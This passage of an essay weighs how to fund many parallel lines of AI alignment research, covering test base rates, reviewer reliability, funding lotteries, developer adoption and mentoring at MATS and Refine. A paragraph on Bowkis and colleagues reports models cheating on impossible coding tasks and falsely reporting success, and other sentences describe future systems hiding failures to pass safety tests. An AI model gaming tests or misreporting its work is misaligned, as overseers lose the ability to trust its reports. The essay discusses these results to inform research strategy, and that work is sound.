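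If each line has only a 1% chance of working on the kind of AI it is meant for, the first 219 lines should go to language models. Putting all 50 there gives a 36% chance of success, compared with 28% for the 35–15 split. The less likely each line is to work, the stronger the reason to concentrate on the most likely kind of AI, because the benefit of adding lines there diminishes more slowly.

Some research may avoid the choice. A theory from agent foundations, for example, might apply both to language models and to whatever replaces them. In the example with 1% chances, one line that works in both cases is worth slightly more than a line on language models and ten times as much as a first line on the alternative alone. That comparison assumes it is about as likely to succeed as the more specific research. It could also still fail for another reason, such as taking 30 years.

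## Whether anyone can tell which line is working

In the calculations so far, a portfolio succeeds if at least one line of research works. In practice, somebody also has to notice that it works, fund the rest of the research and persuade AI developers to use the result, all before the deadline. Fifty independent lines that each have a 5% chance of success have a 92% chance of including one that works. If people have a 50% chance of recognising that line, and developers then have a 50% chance of adopting it, the overall chance of success is only 23%. Adding another 50 lines would raise it to 25%, while increasing the chance of recognition to 60% would raise it to 28%.

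Checking and adoption also take time. If they take three years and the deadline is ten years away, the research has to finish within seven. Six-step research then needs about five times as many lines for the same chance of success.

A test of whether a line of research is working can be good enough for funders deciding which lines to start or continue, yet far too weak for developers deciding which result to rely on, because a developer's mistake can do much more harm. Funders who start a line that produces nothing useful waste a grant, and they waste a few more if they continue it. A developer who relies on a method that doesn't work may release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe.

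### What it is worth to pass a test

Suppose that 2 of 50 lines work, and that a test passes 90% of working lines and 20% of the others. On average, 1.8 working lines pass, and so do 9.6 of the 48 that don't work. Only 16% of the passes are sound. In general, the share is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f),

where b is the share of lines that work, s is the chance that a working line passes, and f is the chance that a line passes although it doesn't work. If f falls from 20% to 1%, only about half a bad line passes on average, and 79% of the passes are sound.

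| Test | Working lines that pass | Other lines that pass | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate of 20% | 1.8 | 9.6 | 16% |
| False-pass rate of 1% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 79% |
| Three independent tests, each with a 20% rate | 1.5 | 0.4 | 79% |
| Three such tests with a shared blind spot | 1.5 | 4.9 | 23% |
| One test with a 20% rate, after adding 50 weaker lines | 2.25 | 19.5 | 10% |

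Even the poor test helps a funder decide which lines to continue. It eliminates about 39 of the 50, with a 1% chance of eliminating both working ones. But about five in six of the methods that pass it don't work, so no developer should rely on a method just because it passed.

Several poor tests can work as well as one good test if their errors are independent. If a line has to pass three of them, 79% of the lines that pass are sound. The shared blind spot in the table is a flaw that one bad line in ten has and none of the three tests can detect. With this blind spot, each test still passes 20% of bad lines overall, but only 23% of the lines that pass all three are sound.

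Adding weak lines lowers the share of passing lines that actually work. If the funder adds 50 lines that each have a 1% chance of working, the portfolio is more likely to contain a working line, but that share falls from 16% to 10%. If developers can use only one method and have no way to choose among those that passed, the extra lines make a good outcome less likely.

A stricter test would help, but it would also reject more working lines. If a test passes half of the working lines and one in 1,000 of the others, about 95% of the lines that pass will work, but there is a 25% chance that both working lines fail. With four working lines, the chance that they all fail is 6%. Funding more lines therefore makes it safer to use a strict test, provided the new lines are about as promising as the old.

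Choosing the line with the highest score also introduces a bias, because that score is likely to be too high. If 50 lines all have a true quality of 50 points, and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest score will average about 72. With 500 lines, it will average about 80. If true quality also varies between lines with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of 50 scores will average about 82, but the true quality of the line with that score will average only about 66. Choosing that line is still sensible, since 66 is well above the average of 50.

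The usual remedy is to test the winner again on fresh data, as Chen and colleagues did with their agents' best methods. The second test removes the bias only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

### Whether alignment has tests worth trusting

In Nelson's fighter example, a flight test showed which design was better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment has no equivalent test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, wrote the paper at UK AISI.

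Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. In others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research includes many of these. One of their examples is deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole body of research is broad enough, which a funder of many bets has to do.

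Nobody can safely put a powerful AI where it could cause serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as how honestly a model answers test questions or how well a technique works on a weaker model. Someone must then judge what the results imply about the powerful AI.

Other sciences face similar problems and correct their errors by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. If alignment researchers make such a mistake, they may discover it only after a company has released a misaligned system.

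Combining many results is hard too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. The three tests with a shared blind spot show how large this effect can be.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI agents do the research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors. They cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still easy to catch, and they don't estimate how many go unnoticed. But a funder who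 uses agents to pursue many more lines of research can expect more bad candidates, and perhaps more convincing ones.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the field. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some research by whether a number goes up or down, such as how often a model flatters its users. Ordinary empirical science also requires people to interpret experiments, but they have a good record of doing so, helped by new data and formal methods such as mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think and argue, and disagreements often last indefinitely.

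Carlsmith classes much alignment research as empirical, including most of what he thinks is necessary to build AI that does alignment research as well as the best people. He expects that getting all the way to safe superintelligence will also require conceptual work, such as theories of agency and overall arguments that a system is safe. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve how people evaluate the rest. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on debate and similar methods of supervision.

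Research that takes years to produce can still be easy to check. Soares gave general relativity as an example of work that needs years of solitary thought, but astronomers could test its predictions once Einstein had written it down, so it would not count as conceptual by Carlsmith's definition. A line of alignment theory might take 25 years to develop and then make a prediction that a laboratory could test in a month. A funder would still have trouble deciding in year ten whether to keep funding it, but developers might have good grounds for relying on it in year 25. Even if anyone could check a mathematical theory's proofs, its assumptions might not fit real AI systems, and judging whether they do would still be hard.

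One reader of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that he underrates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. If the reader is right, empirical and conceptual research are less distinct than Carlsmith suggests. Empirical alignment research could then be harder to evaluate than he thinks, or people could be better at judging conceptual work than he thinks.

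The main counterargument is that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this holds for academic research, including alignment. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* adds that researchers only need to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than recognise a complete solution.

People rely on this advantage whenever they hire someone to do work they could not do themselves. Sceptics reply that customers often hire badly because they lack the skill to do the work. The base-rate example also depends on how often bad proposals pass, not on how much easier checking is than inventing. Checking a proposed solution might take a hundredth of the effort of inventing it and still let through one bad proposal in five. In an online discussion of the claim, one defender doubted that people could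 reliably reject every bad proposal, but thought that rejecting some good ones mattered much less because AI systems could generate more.

Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment by themselves already assumes that they would recognise a solution. This weakens the objection as a case against parallel funding in particular, because a funder who backs a single line needs that ability too. Funding many lines does make the need greater, because there are more wrong answers to reject.

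Some alignment failures are also measurable today, including the ten that Chen and colleagues gave their agents. Whether that is enough depends on which failures matter. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats as trivial the case in which developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. Its author is quite positive about how aligned current models are, but worried about future ones. If the trivial case is the real one, good tests exist and a large portfolio makes sense. If future systems can hide their failures, a line of research may score well because it has taught a model to pass the tests while its failures remain.

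Funders could measure how often flawed research gets past them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving reviewers research problems whose answers are already known, and having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them. A funder could use the second exercise to estimate this rate, though planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Reviewers would have to catch about 300 planted errors without missing one to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%.

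### How well experts choose what to fund

The largest studies of how well reviewers choose research come from outside alignment. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree at all about which applications were better. An application's result seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

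The sample behind that result was unusual. As Erosheva, Martinková and Lee pointed out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, all 25 applications eventually won funding, and reviewers will seem to disagree more when the applications are all about equally good. Erosheva and colleagues showed this using scores for 72 biomedical applications. A single reviewer's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, was about 0.4 across all 72, but low, and sometimes zero, among only the best applications.

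*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* shows the same pattern. Pairs of reviewers made the same funding judgement on 81–82% of the poorer applications but on only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Reviewers can recognise weak proposals fairly well but are much worse at picking the best of the good ones.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

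kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, but they used about four. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did. A small field like alignment would struggle to find 14 qualified reviewers who had not trained together, and choosing closer specialists might not increase agreement.

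Agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, since most researchers once agreed that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Comparing reviewers' scores with the research that follows is a better test. In an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, better scores predicted better research. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations.

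Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20%, since grants with worse scores would rarely be funded today. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded the better-scoring half, a grant that ended up in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

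The two findings are compatible. Averaged over many grants, better scores go with better results, but individual results vary so much that a score is a poor predictor of how any one grant will turn out. Both analyses leave out the applications that reviewers rejected, where the worst mistakes might be.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided this problem by following 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. Wang tested whether a single reviewer's unusual enthusiasm identifies work that others overlook, by comparing ways to choose a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted. Papers chosen by average score ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers chosen at random, while those chosen by one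 reviewer's unusual enthusiasm did no better than chance.

This is a reason to be cautious about letting individuals give out money on their own judgement, as Manifund does, but it isn't conclusive. Wang measured scores instead of watching people use real golden tickets, and could find citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. He also compared average citations, whereas someone who funds many bets is hoping for a rare success. Finally, the reviewers had finished papers to judge, which is more than a funder has when a line of research is about to start.

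None of these studies measures whether research is correct. A persuasive but flawed approach to alignment could attract many citations from people who build on it.

### Drawing lots among plausible proposals

If reviewers can reject bad proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can draw lots among those that pass. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have done this. It also raises the objection that the draw may fund one proposal over a clearly stronger one that also passed.

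The Volkswagen Foundation made the most direct comparison between lotteries and expert choice. In each round from 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals for risky research. The foundation then drew the same number by lottery from all eligible proposals, including the jury's choices. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that 60% of the projects in each group produced publications. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), from DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, adds that the two groups also had similar patents and later careers.

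The programme funded only 183 projects, including those from before the lottery, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The jury's favourites could also be drawn in the lottery, which would make the groups more alike.

The Austrian Science Fund has used a lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme for speculative research. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation that compared the programme with the fund's ordinary grants. Winning a grant from the programme depended less on applicants' past citations, and citations to the resulting work varied more. About a quarter of the grant holders said they had missed their original aims. More variation is useful to someone who needs one outstanding result. However, the programme also asked for riskier proposals, so the lottery may not have caused the extra variation.

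Other trials provide less evidence about selection. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applicants pass the Academy's quality threshold, but that the Academy needs more time to assess the research. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compares winners and losers of a funding lottery in New Zealand and finds no clear difference in publications or citations. This comparison measures the effect of funding rather than the quality of selection, and its sample of 88 researchers was too small to rule out a fairly large effect.

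For alignment, a lottery is a reasonable way to decide which lines to start once reviewers have removed the weak proposals. A simple draw would not spread money across families, because if 80% of the eligible proposals rely on one assumption, they will get about 80% of the grants. A funder can correct this by holding a separate draw for each family. However, a lottery would be a reckless way to decide which method to rely on.

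### Whether developers would use a method that works

A developer may have good evidence that a method works and still not use it. Dung and Mai name cost as the clearest weakness of Scientist AI and amplification. Carlsmith also mentions trade-offs between extra safety and staying competitive. He lists too little time and too little investment among the ways to fail even with excellent automated researchers. He says he has no clever answer beyond doing the work and making the time.

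Cost also affects which of the passing methods developers choose. In the base-rate example, fewer than two of the 11 or so methods that pass actually work. If developers choose the cheapest, and methods that do less tend to cost less, they have a less than 16% chance of choosing one that works.

Carlsmith notes that companies also need ways to evaluate AI's work on ordinary tasks, such as product design or biology, so they have commercial reasons to solve part of the problem. A safety method that makes a product more reliable may spread without any pressure, but one that only prevents a rare catastrophe doesn't have that advantage.

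Safety also depends on more than one developer. If five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has an 80% chance of adopting a sound method, the chance that all five adopt one is 33%. Carlsmith wrote in the discussion of his essay that he was very worried about the least cautious developers pushing ahead too early, and that he expected norms and laws to play an important role.

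A method can also arrive too late for developers to use in the design they have chosen. Suppose the deadline is ten years away. A technique that companies can add to existing models might take six months to put into use, which leaves nine and a half years for research. One that needs a new kind of system might take four years, which leaves six. A six-step line of research that takes 30 years on average has a 1.3% chance of finishing in nine and a half years but only a 0.15% chance in six. A funder who wants variety may therefore have to start the most unusual lines first, because developers would need the longest to adopt them.

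Developers could shorten the delay by preparing to use a method before anyone knows whether it works, as vaccine companies did when they began manufacturing during their trials. A philanthropist could pay for some of this, for instance by funding engineers to build promising methods into a company's current models. That would also provide a harder test than a small experiment, as Wen and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4 did. But with a false-pass rate of 20%, developers who prepared every method that passed would build nine or ten that don't work for every one or two that do.

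## Whether there are enough mentors to sustain many lines

Few researchers stay with one problem for 30 years, so a line of research that takes that long has to pass from one group to the next. A line passed from mentors to students is a lineage. A funder can pay for more students within months, but training someone to teach them takes years.

### What a mentor passes on

Researchers publish what they found, but seldom which ideas failed, how they noticed, or why they chose one problem over another. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a fellowship programme that trains AI safety researchers, wrote in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that mentors have a lot of this unwritten knowledge and that newcomers can hardly get it elsewhere. Mentors also give quick feedback and steer people away from predictable mistakes. Kidd noted that alignment has little ground truth compared with most sciences.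 An alignment theorist may learn that an idea is wrong only from someone who has watched a similar one fail, whereas a chemist can usually find out from an experiment.

A line with one or two experts can lose all this when they leave. Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A line with one expert has a 35% chance of keeping that person for ten years and a 4% chance for 30. With two experts and no successors, the chance that at least one remains is 58% after ten years and 8% after 30. But if whoever stays always trains a replacement within the year, the line ends only when both leave in the same year, so it has a 90% chance of lasting ten years and a 74% chance of lasting 30. Training successors matters much more for a long line than starting with a second expert, though the remaining expert does less research while teaching.

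### Splitting a fixed amount of mentoring

Suppose a funder has a fixed amount of mentoring, m, to divide equally among n lines, and each line has a small chance of success equal to a(m/n)^b, where a is a constant. The expected number of successes is

n × a(m/n)^b = a × m^b × n^(1−b).

The exponent b measures how strongly a line's chance of success depends on mentoring. Halving a line's mentoring cuts that chance by 29% if b is 0.5, by half if b is 1, and by three quarters if b is 2. Spreading the mentoring over more lines raises the expected number of successes if b is below 1 and lowers it if b is above 1.

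A value below 1 fits research where the first few conversations with a mentor provide most of the benefit, because a capable newcomer mainly needs to hear what others have tried. If a student has to master an unfamiliar theory before contributing anything, a little mentoring is nearly useless, and a value above 1 fits better.

In this example, 24 mentors are split evenly among three lines, eight to a line, and each line has an 8% chance of success. Splitting them among 12 lines instead leaves each line with two mentors, a quarter as many. If b is 0.5, each line's chance halves to 4%, and the expected number of successes doubles from 0.24 to 0.48. If b is 2, each line's chance falls to 0.5%, and the expected number falls to 0.06. The table gives the chance of at least one success if the lines are independent.

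| Lines | Mentors per line | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 4 | 29% | 22% | 11% |
| 12 | 2 | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| 24 | 1 | 50% | 21% | 3% |

With b fixed below 1, the formula would imply that mentors should be spread over ever more lines, even at a few minutes per line, which is absurd. More plausibly, b is above 1 when a line has hardly any mentoring and falls below 1 once it has plenty, much as Kitcher's methods achieved little until enough people worked on them. For example, if a line has a 1% chance of success with one mentor, 5% with three and 8.8% with eight, then eight lines with three mentors each have a 34% chance of at least one success, compared with 21% for 24 lines with one mentor each and 24% for three lines with eight each. The best plan is to give each line just enough mentoring to bring b down to 1 and to start as many lines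 as that allows.

### What records of mentors and students show

Nobody has measured b for alignment, but scientists have compiled large family trees of who trained whom in other fields. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) counted how many students were trained by each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. This count is useful here because a lineage continues only if students become mentors. They compared the real family tree with random ones that kept each mathematician's dates and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom.

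Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than expected. When a mentor trained ten or more people, those taught in the first third of the mentor's career later trained 29% more students than expected, and those taught in the last third trained 31% fewer than expected.

So a line of research with few people can survive, and a founder who wants successors has some reason to start training them early. But Malmgren and colleagues offered explanations that don't depend on the quality of teaching. Mentors with few students may choose, or attract, people with more talent for mentoring. Ambitious students may also seek out a rising mathematician early, while less ambitious ones come later.

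*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) studied 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It counted mentees as surviving in academia if they trained at least one mentee of their own within 25 years of graduating. It compared the quarter of mentees who shared their mentor with the most other mentees (big groups) with the quarter who shared theirs with the fewest (small groups). In the 1990s, mentees from big groups survived 30% to 40% less often. However, survivors from big groups tended to train more people and earn more citations a year than survivors from small groups.

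Xing and colleagues suggest that mentees in big groups compete for the mentor's limited time. If so, the figures allow a very rough estimate of b. If a mentee in a big group gets a quarter as much time as one in a small group, a survival rate 35% lower would imply a b of about 0.3, which favours spreading mentors out. But the fourfold difference in time is an assumption, and training a student of one's own is much easier than solving alignment. Survivors from big groups have better results, which suggests that the answer could be different for exceptional work. Students who never planned an academic career may also prefer big groups.

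Mentors may matter more at the top of a field. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports on a study by Uzzi, Ma and Mukherjee that linked 37,157 scientists and mentees to the 1,167,518 papers they produced between 1960 and 2017. The study found that protégés whose mentors later won scientific prizes were two to four times as likely as otherwise similar protégés to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. According to Chemistry World, stars were those who ranked among the most-cited 25%.

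The protégés who did best worked on original topics rather than their mentors' and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This is encouraging for a funder who wants variety, because it suggests that a good mentor can pass on research skills without passing on a particular line of research. But students and mentors choose each other, and comparing students with similar records cannot remove differences that the records don't show, such as promise that a future prizewinner noticed in an interview. A funder would need to assign students to mentors at random to find out how much the mentoring itself achieved.

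Mentors also give students access to leading multidisciplinary journals. Scientists seldom appear as senior author in one unless they have published there before as a junior author. Xing and colleagues mention this "chaperone effect" among the ways mentors shape careers. The effect is stronger in medicine and biology than in the natural sciences. This may be because mentors teach students how to write for such journals, because editors trust familiar names, or because the strongest students work with people who publish there. Whatever the cause, good work in a new line of alignment research may get little notice if the line has no established mentor.

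Having more than one mentor may also help. *A genealogical approach to academic success* finds, in records of more than 95,000 scientists, that having several supervisors is associated with more success than having one. It describes choosing mentors from diverse backgrounds as high-risk and high-gain, which would suit a funder who makes many bets in the hope of one outstanding result.

### Refine

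In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity. He tried to guide the newcomers without teaching them to think like their mentors. He wanted more researchers like Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy, who had each started their own research direction.

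Shimi explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He believed that no current approach would yield a full solution and that the field needed many more people working on the problem from different angles. He thought newcomers faced three obstacles. First, almost every training programme relied on established researchers, so students absorbed their mentors' assumptions about the problem and then found it hard to imagine a very different approach. Second, many people wrongly believed that they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Third, those who started alone got almost no feedback.

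Refine paid five people to develop their own ideas from August to October 2022. Shimi selected them first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. They spent the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and ways of thinking about the alignment problem. For the remaining ten weeks, they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and flaws with Shimi, wrote up the ideas they dropped, and developed the rest. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor who could see merits and problems in almost any approach, instead of supervising work on a topic of his own. His mentoring saved time for established researchers, five of whom agreed to judge some of the results at the end.

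In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), published a few weeks after the programme finished, Shimi reported what had become of the participants:

- two were pursuing their own research bets, though not radically different ones from established approaches;
- one was still building a research bet;
- one had found a neglected way to help the field grow;
- one felt a need to learn more before working directly on alignment.

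Shimi scored this as none out of five against his original aim. He was happy with much else. Participants had published about 25 posts, several researchers told him that they understood the alignment problem deeply, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

He blamed the result partly on recruitment. Conjecture had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for people already interested in AI risk, so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. Each participant also lacked at least one trait he now thought essential, such as the ability to generate ideas independently or tolerate the strain of working alone. In hindsight, he would have begun with a broad survey of existing work and exercises in finding its weaknesses. He thought participants with that background would have needed far less help to make their ideas relevant to alignment.

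Five people over three months is too small a test to show that the idea cannot work. If each participant had a one-in-five chance of producing a radically new direction, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Shimi also judged the research directions within weeks of their start, when even a good one might look unremarkable.

Refine relied on a single mentor, Shimi, and ended when he decided to do something else. Conjecture planned no second group. Shimi said that aiming properly at Refine's target would take more effort, that MATS was training conceptual researchers well and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and that his own research on how to tackle alignment was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the target, because creating new researchers leaves them to find out what needs doing, and he thought he had a plan for working on that himself. He wrote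 that delegating to the next generation might be right if there were more time before the deadline.

### Apprenticeship at MATS

Shimi called MATS's approach an accelerated PhD. Fellows join a stream, which one or more mentors organise around a research agenda, and work on a project for 10 to 12 weeks. For summer 2026, its largest programme so far, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet a research manager weekly. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's admissions data, 2,203 people applied for the summer places and about 120 received offers.

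By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni. It said that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, and that alumni had founded more than 30 initiatives. In autumn 2026 MATS ran seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last two were new. Alignment research falls mostly under the first two, so the number of tracks overstates how many alignment approaches MATS supports.

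Mentors differ in how much they let fellows choose. In the autumn programme, mentors in a stream on scheming set the general direction. Mentors in a stream on cybersecurity tests assign the direction but let the fellow choose the tactics. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost anything useful and feasible.

MATS also influences which lines gain students through its choice of mentors. Kidd described the process in January 2026 on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A committee of roughly 20 to 40 leading researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates would-be mentors. Kidd thought the committee might be biased in some ways, so MATS adds some mentors for variety.

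Its organisers value originality but do not try to maximise it. In an online discussion in 2023, one of them wrote that good original work comes from combining broad knowledge across disciplines, deep technical knowledge and careful thinking about how one knows things. Kidd advised fellows that year to learn how their mentors think without deferring to them, and noted that several fellows had usefully criticised their mentors' agendas. On the podcast he said that more ideas and more bets were good, but he thought it would be counterproductive for someone very good at running experiments to stop and look for a new paradigm, because he still considered the field's central ideas its best bets.

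Kidd also named alumni who had started new directions, including founders of the research organisations Timaeus, Simplex and Apollo Research. This counts against the view that apprentices only repeat their mentors' work, although a new organisation may still reflect its founders' training and assumptions. Even if only one in 50 of the 631 alumni began a new line, that would make about 13 new lines, more than Refine could have produced if every participant had succeeded.

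### Whether mentors are what limits the field

MATS does not seem to lack people willing to mentor for an hour a week. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, and Kidd said in January 2026 that mentor applications were growing by about 50% a year, while the field grew by about 25%. There is stronger evidence of a shortage of people to lead a line of research for years, which takes much more than an hour a week.

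Kidd distinguished research leads, who decide what a group should work on and why, from contributors, who carry out the work. He thought a shortage of contributors slows existing lines, while a shortage of leads limits the number of lines. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. After a long hiring freeze, MIRI immediately hired five people when one new lead joined. Few new organisations had formed despite enormous interest in alignment.

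Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations said that senior people who could supervise others were scarce, even where they had money. They therefore hired mainly people who needed little supervision, and relied above all on references from researchers they trusted. On the podcast, Kidd said that one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 direct reports. Meeting each of them for an hour a week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week.

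These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has an interest in concluding that the field needs more trained people. Some large organisations told MATS that they could supervise more staff but could not get approval for new posts. Coefficient Giving's view that technical safety lacks both money and talent is consistent with a shortage of leads, but doesn't show that leads are the main constraint.

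The job market also gives newcomers who want a salary good reason to join an existing line instead of starting one. MATS found that employers mostly wanted "iterators", who run experiments quickly on established agendas. Kidd said that nobody was hiring "connectors", who start new agendas, because people good at this usually lead their own organisations. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments.

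It is also hard to tell which newcomers deserve scarce mentoring. *MATS fellow selection* reports that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even after MATS changed how it chose people. Mentors may give every cohort similar ratings regardless of quality, so the stable averages don't prove that the fellows' quality stayed constant.

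### Ways to stretch the supply

A funder could concentrate mentors on a few lines at first and branch out as their students become mentors. In the discussion with the MATS organiser, another participant suggested that the field develop five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer, because time and resources were short. Concentrating makes sense if b is above 1. Suppose the 24 mentors in the earlier example work on three lines, and every mentor, including the new ones, trains one more every four years. After eight years there are 96 mentors, enough to put eight on each of 12 lines.

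However, the nine new lines start eight years late. If research takes six steps that average five years each, a line that starts 24 years before the deadline has a 35% chance of finishing in time, and one that starts eight years later has an 11% chance. If the deadline is ten years away, the late lines would have two years left and a chance of about 1 in 250,000. Their leads would also have trained on the first three lines and might share their assumptions, so the 12 lines could amount to three families of similar research. Starting a small team in each of several families, and giving more mentors to the teams that begin to train successors, avoids some of the delay and overlap.

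Senior people recruited from other fields bring judgement they have already spent years developing, and may also have students, collaborators and unfamiliar ways of thinking. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the people best placed to pursue new ideas are typically experts in another area, though some have instead spent years immersed in alignment. In August 2026 MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. One track is for academics and industry researchers moving into AI safety, and another is for people founding new agendas.

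The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. They will still have to learn what earlier alignment researchers tried, and Refine suggests teaching them this at the beginning. Two years may be enough to establish a new line but not to finish a long one, so a residency helps mainly if someone keeps paying afterwards. If AI that can replace the best AI researchers arrives in 2027, most of the residents will have barely started.

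Self-directed researchers need less of a mentor's time, and their success may depend on it less. Money is a small obstacle. At the $7,680 a month that MATS pays fellows who stay on after the main programme, $1 million supports about 11 people for a year, not counting computing. But Kidd wrote in an online comment that many rejected MATS applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers for whom independent research was a worse option. Lack of feedback was one of the obstacles that led Shimi to start Refine. A funder could pay a few generalist reviewers to critique independent researchers' work regularly, which would take much less time than supervising them.

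AI assistance seems likely to make experienced people more productive before it replaces them. People MATS interviewed said that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively because they noticed badly designed code that junior engineers often accepted. Human guidance may matter little when a task has a clear score, since the AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested did no better when they started from human proposals. A line of research without such a score still needs someone who can recognise a promising result. With AI doing the routine work, that person could perhaps run a line that once needed a whole team.

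The same change could cut off the supply of successors. Organisations told MATS that within two to five years they expected to need fewer junior people for technical work. Junior posts are one of the main ways people learn to lead research, so a line could speed up and still have nobody to take it over. A lack of successors would matter a great deal for a line that will take 15 years even with AI help, but hardly at all if the deadline is three years away.

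Kidd saw another use for slow lines of research. Work that would take people until 2063 might take far less time once AI systems can do much of it, he said, and the more people understand beforehand, the easier it will be to hand over to those systems. Even a line with one or two experts is then worth continuing to fund, provided they document enough for others to carry on. A funder could pay them to record their failed attempts and the reasons for their choices, which papers usually leave out.
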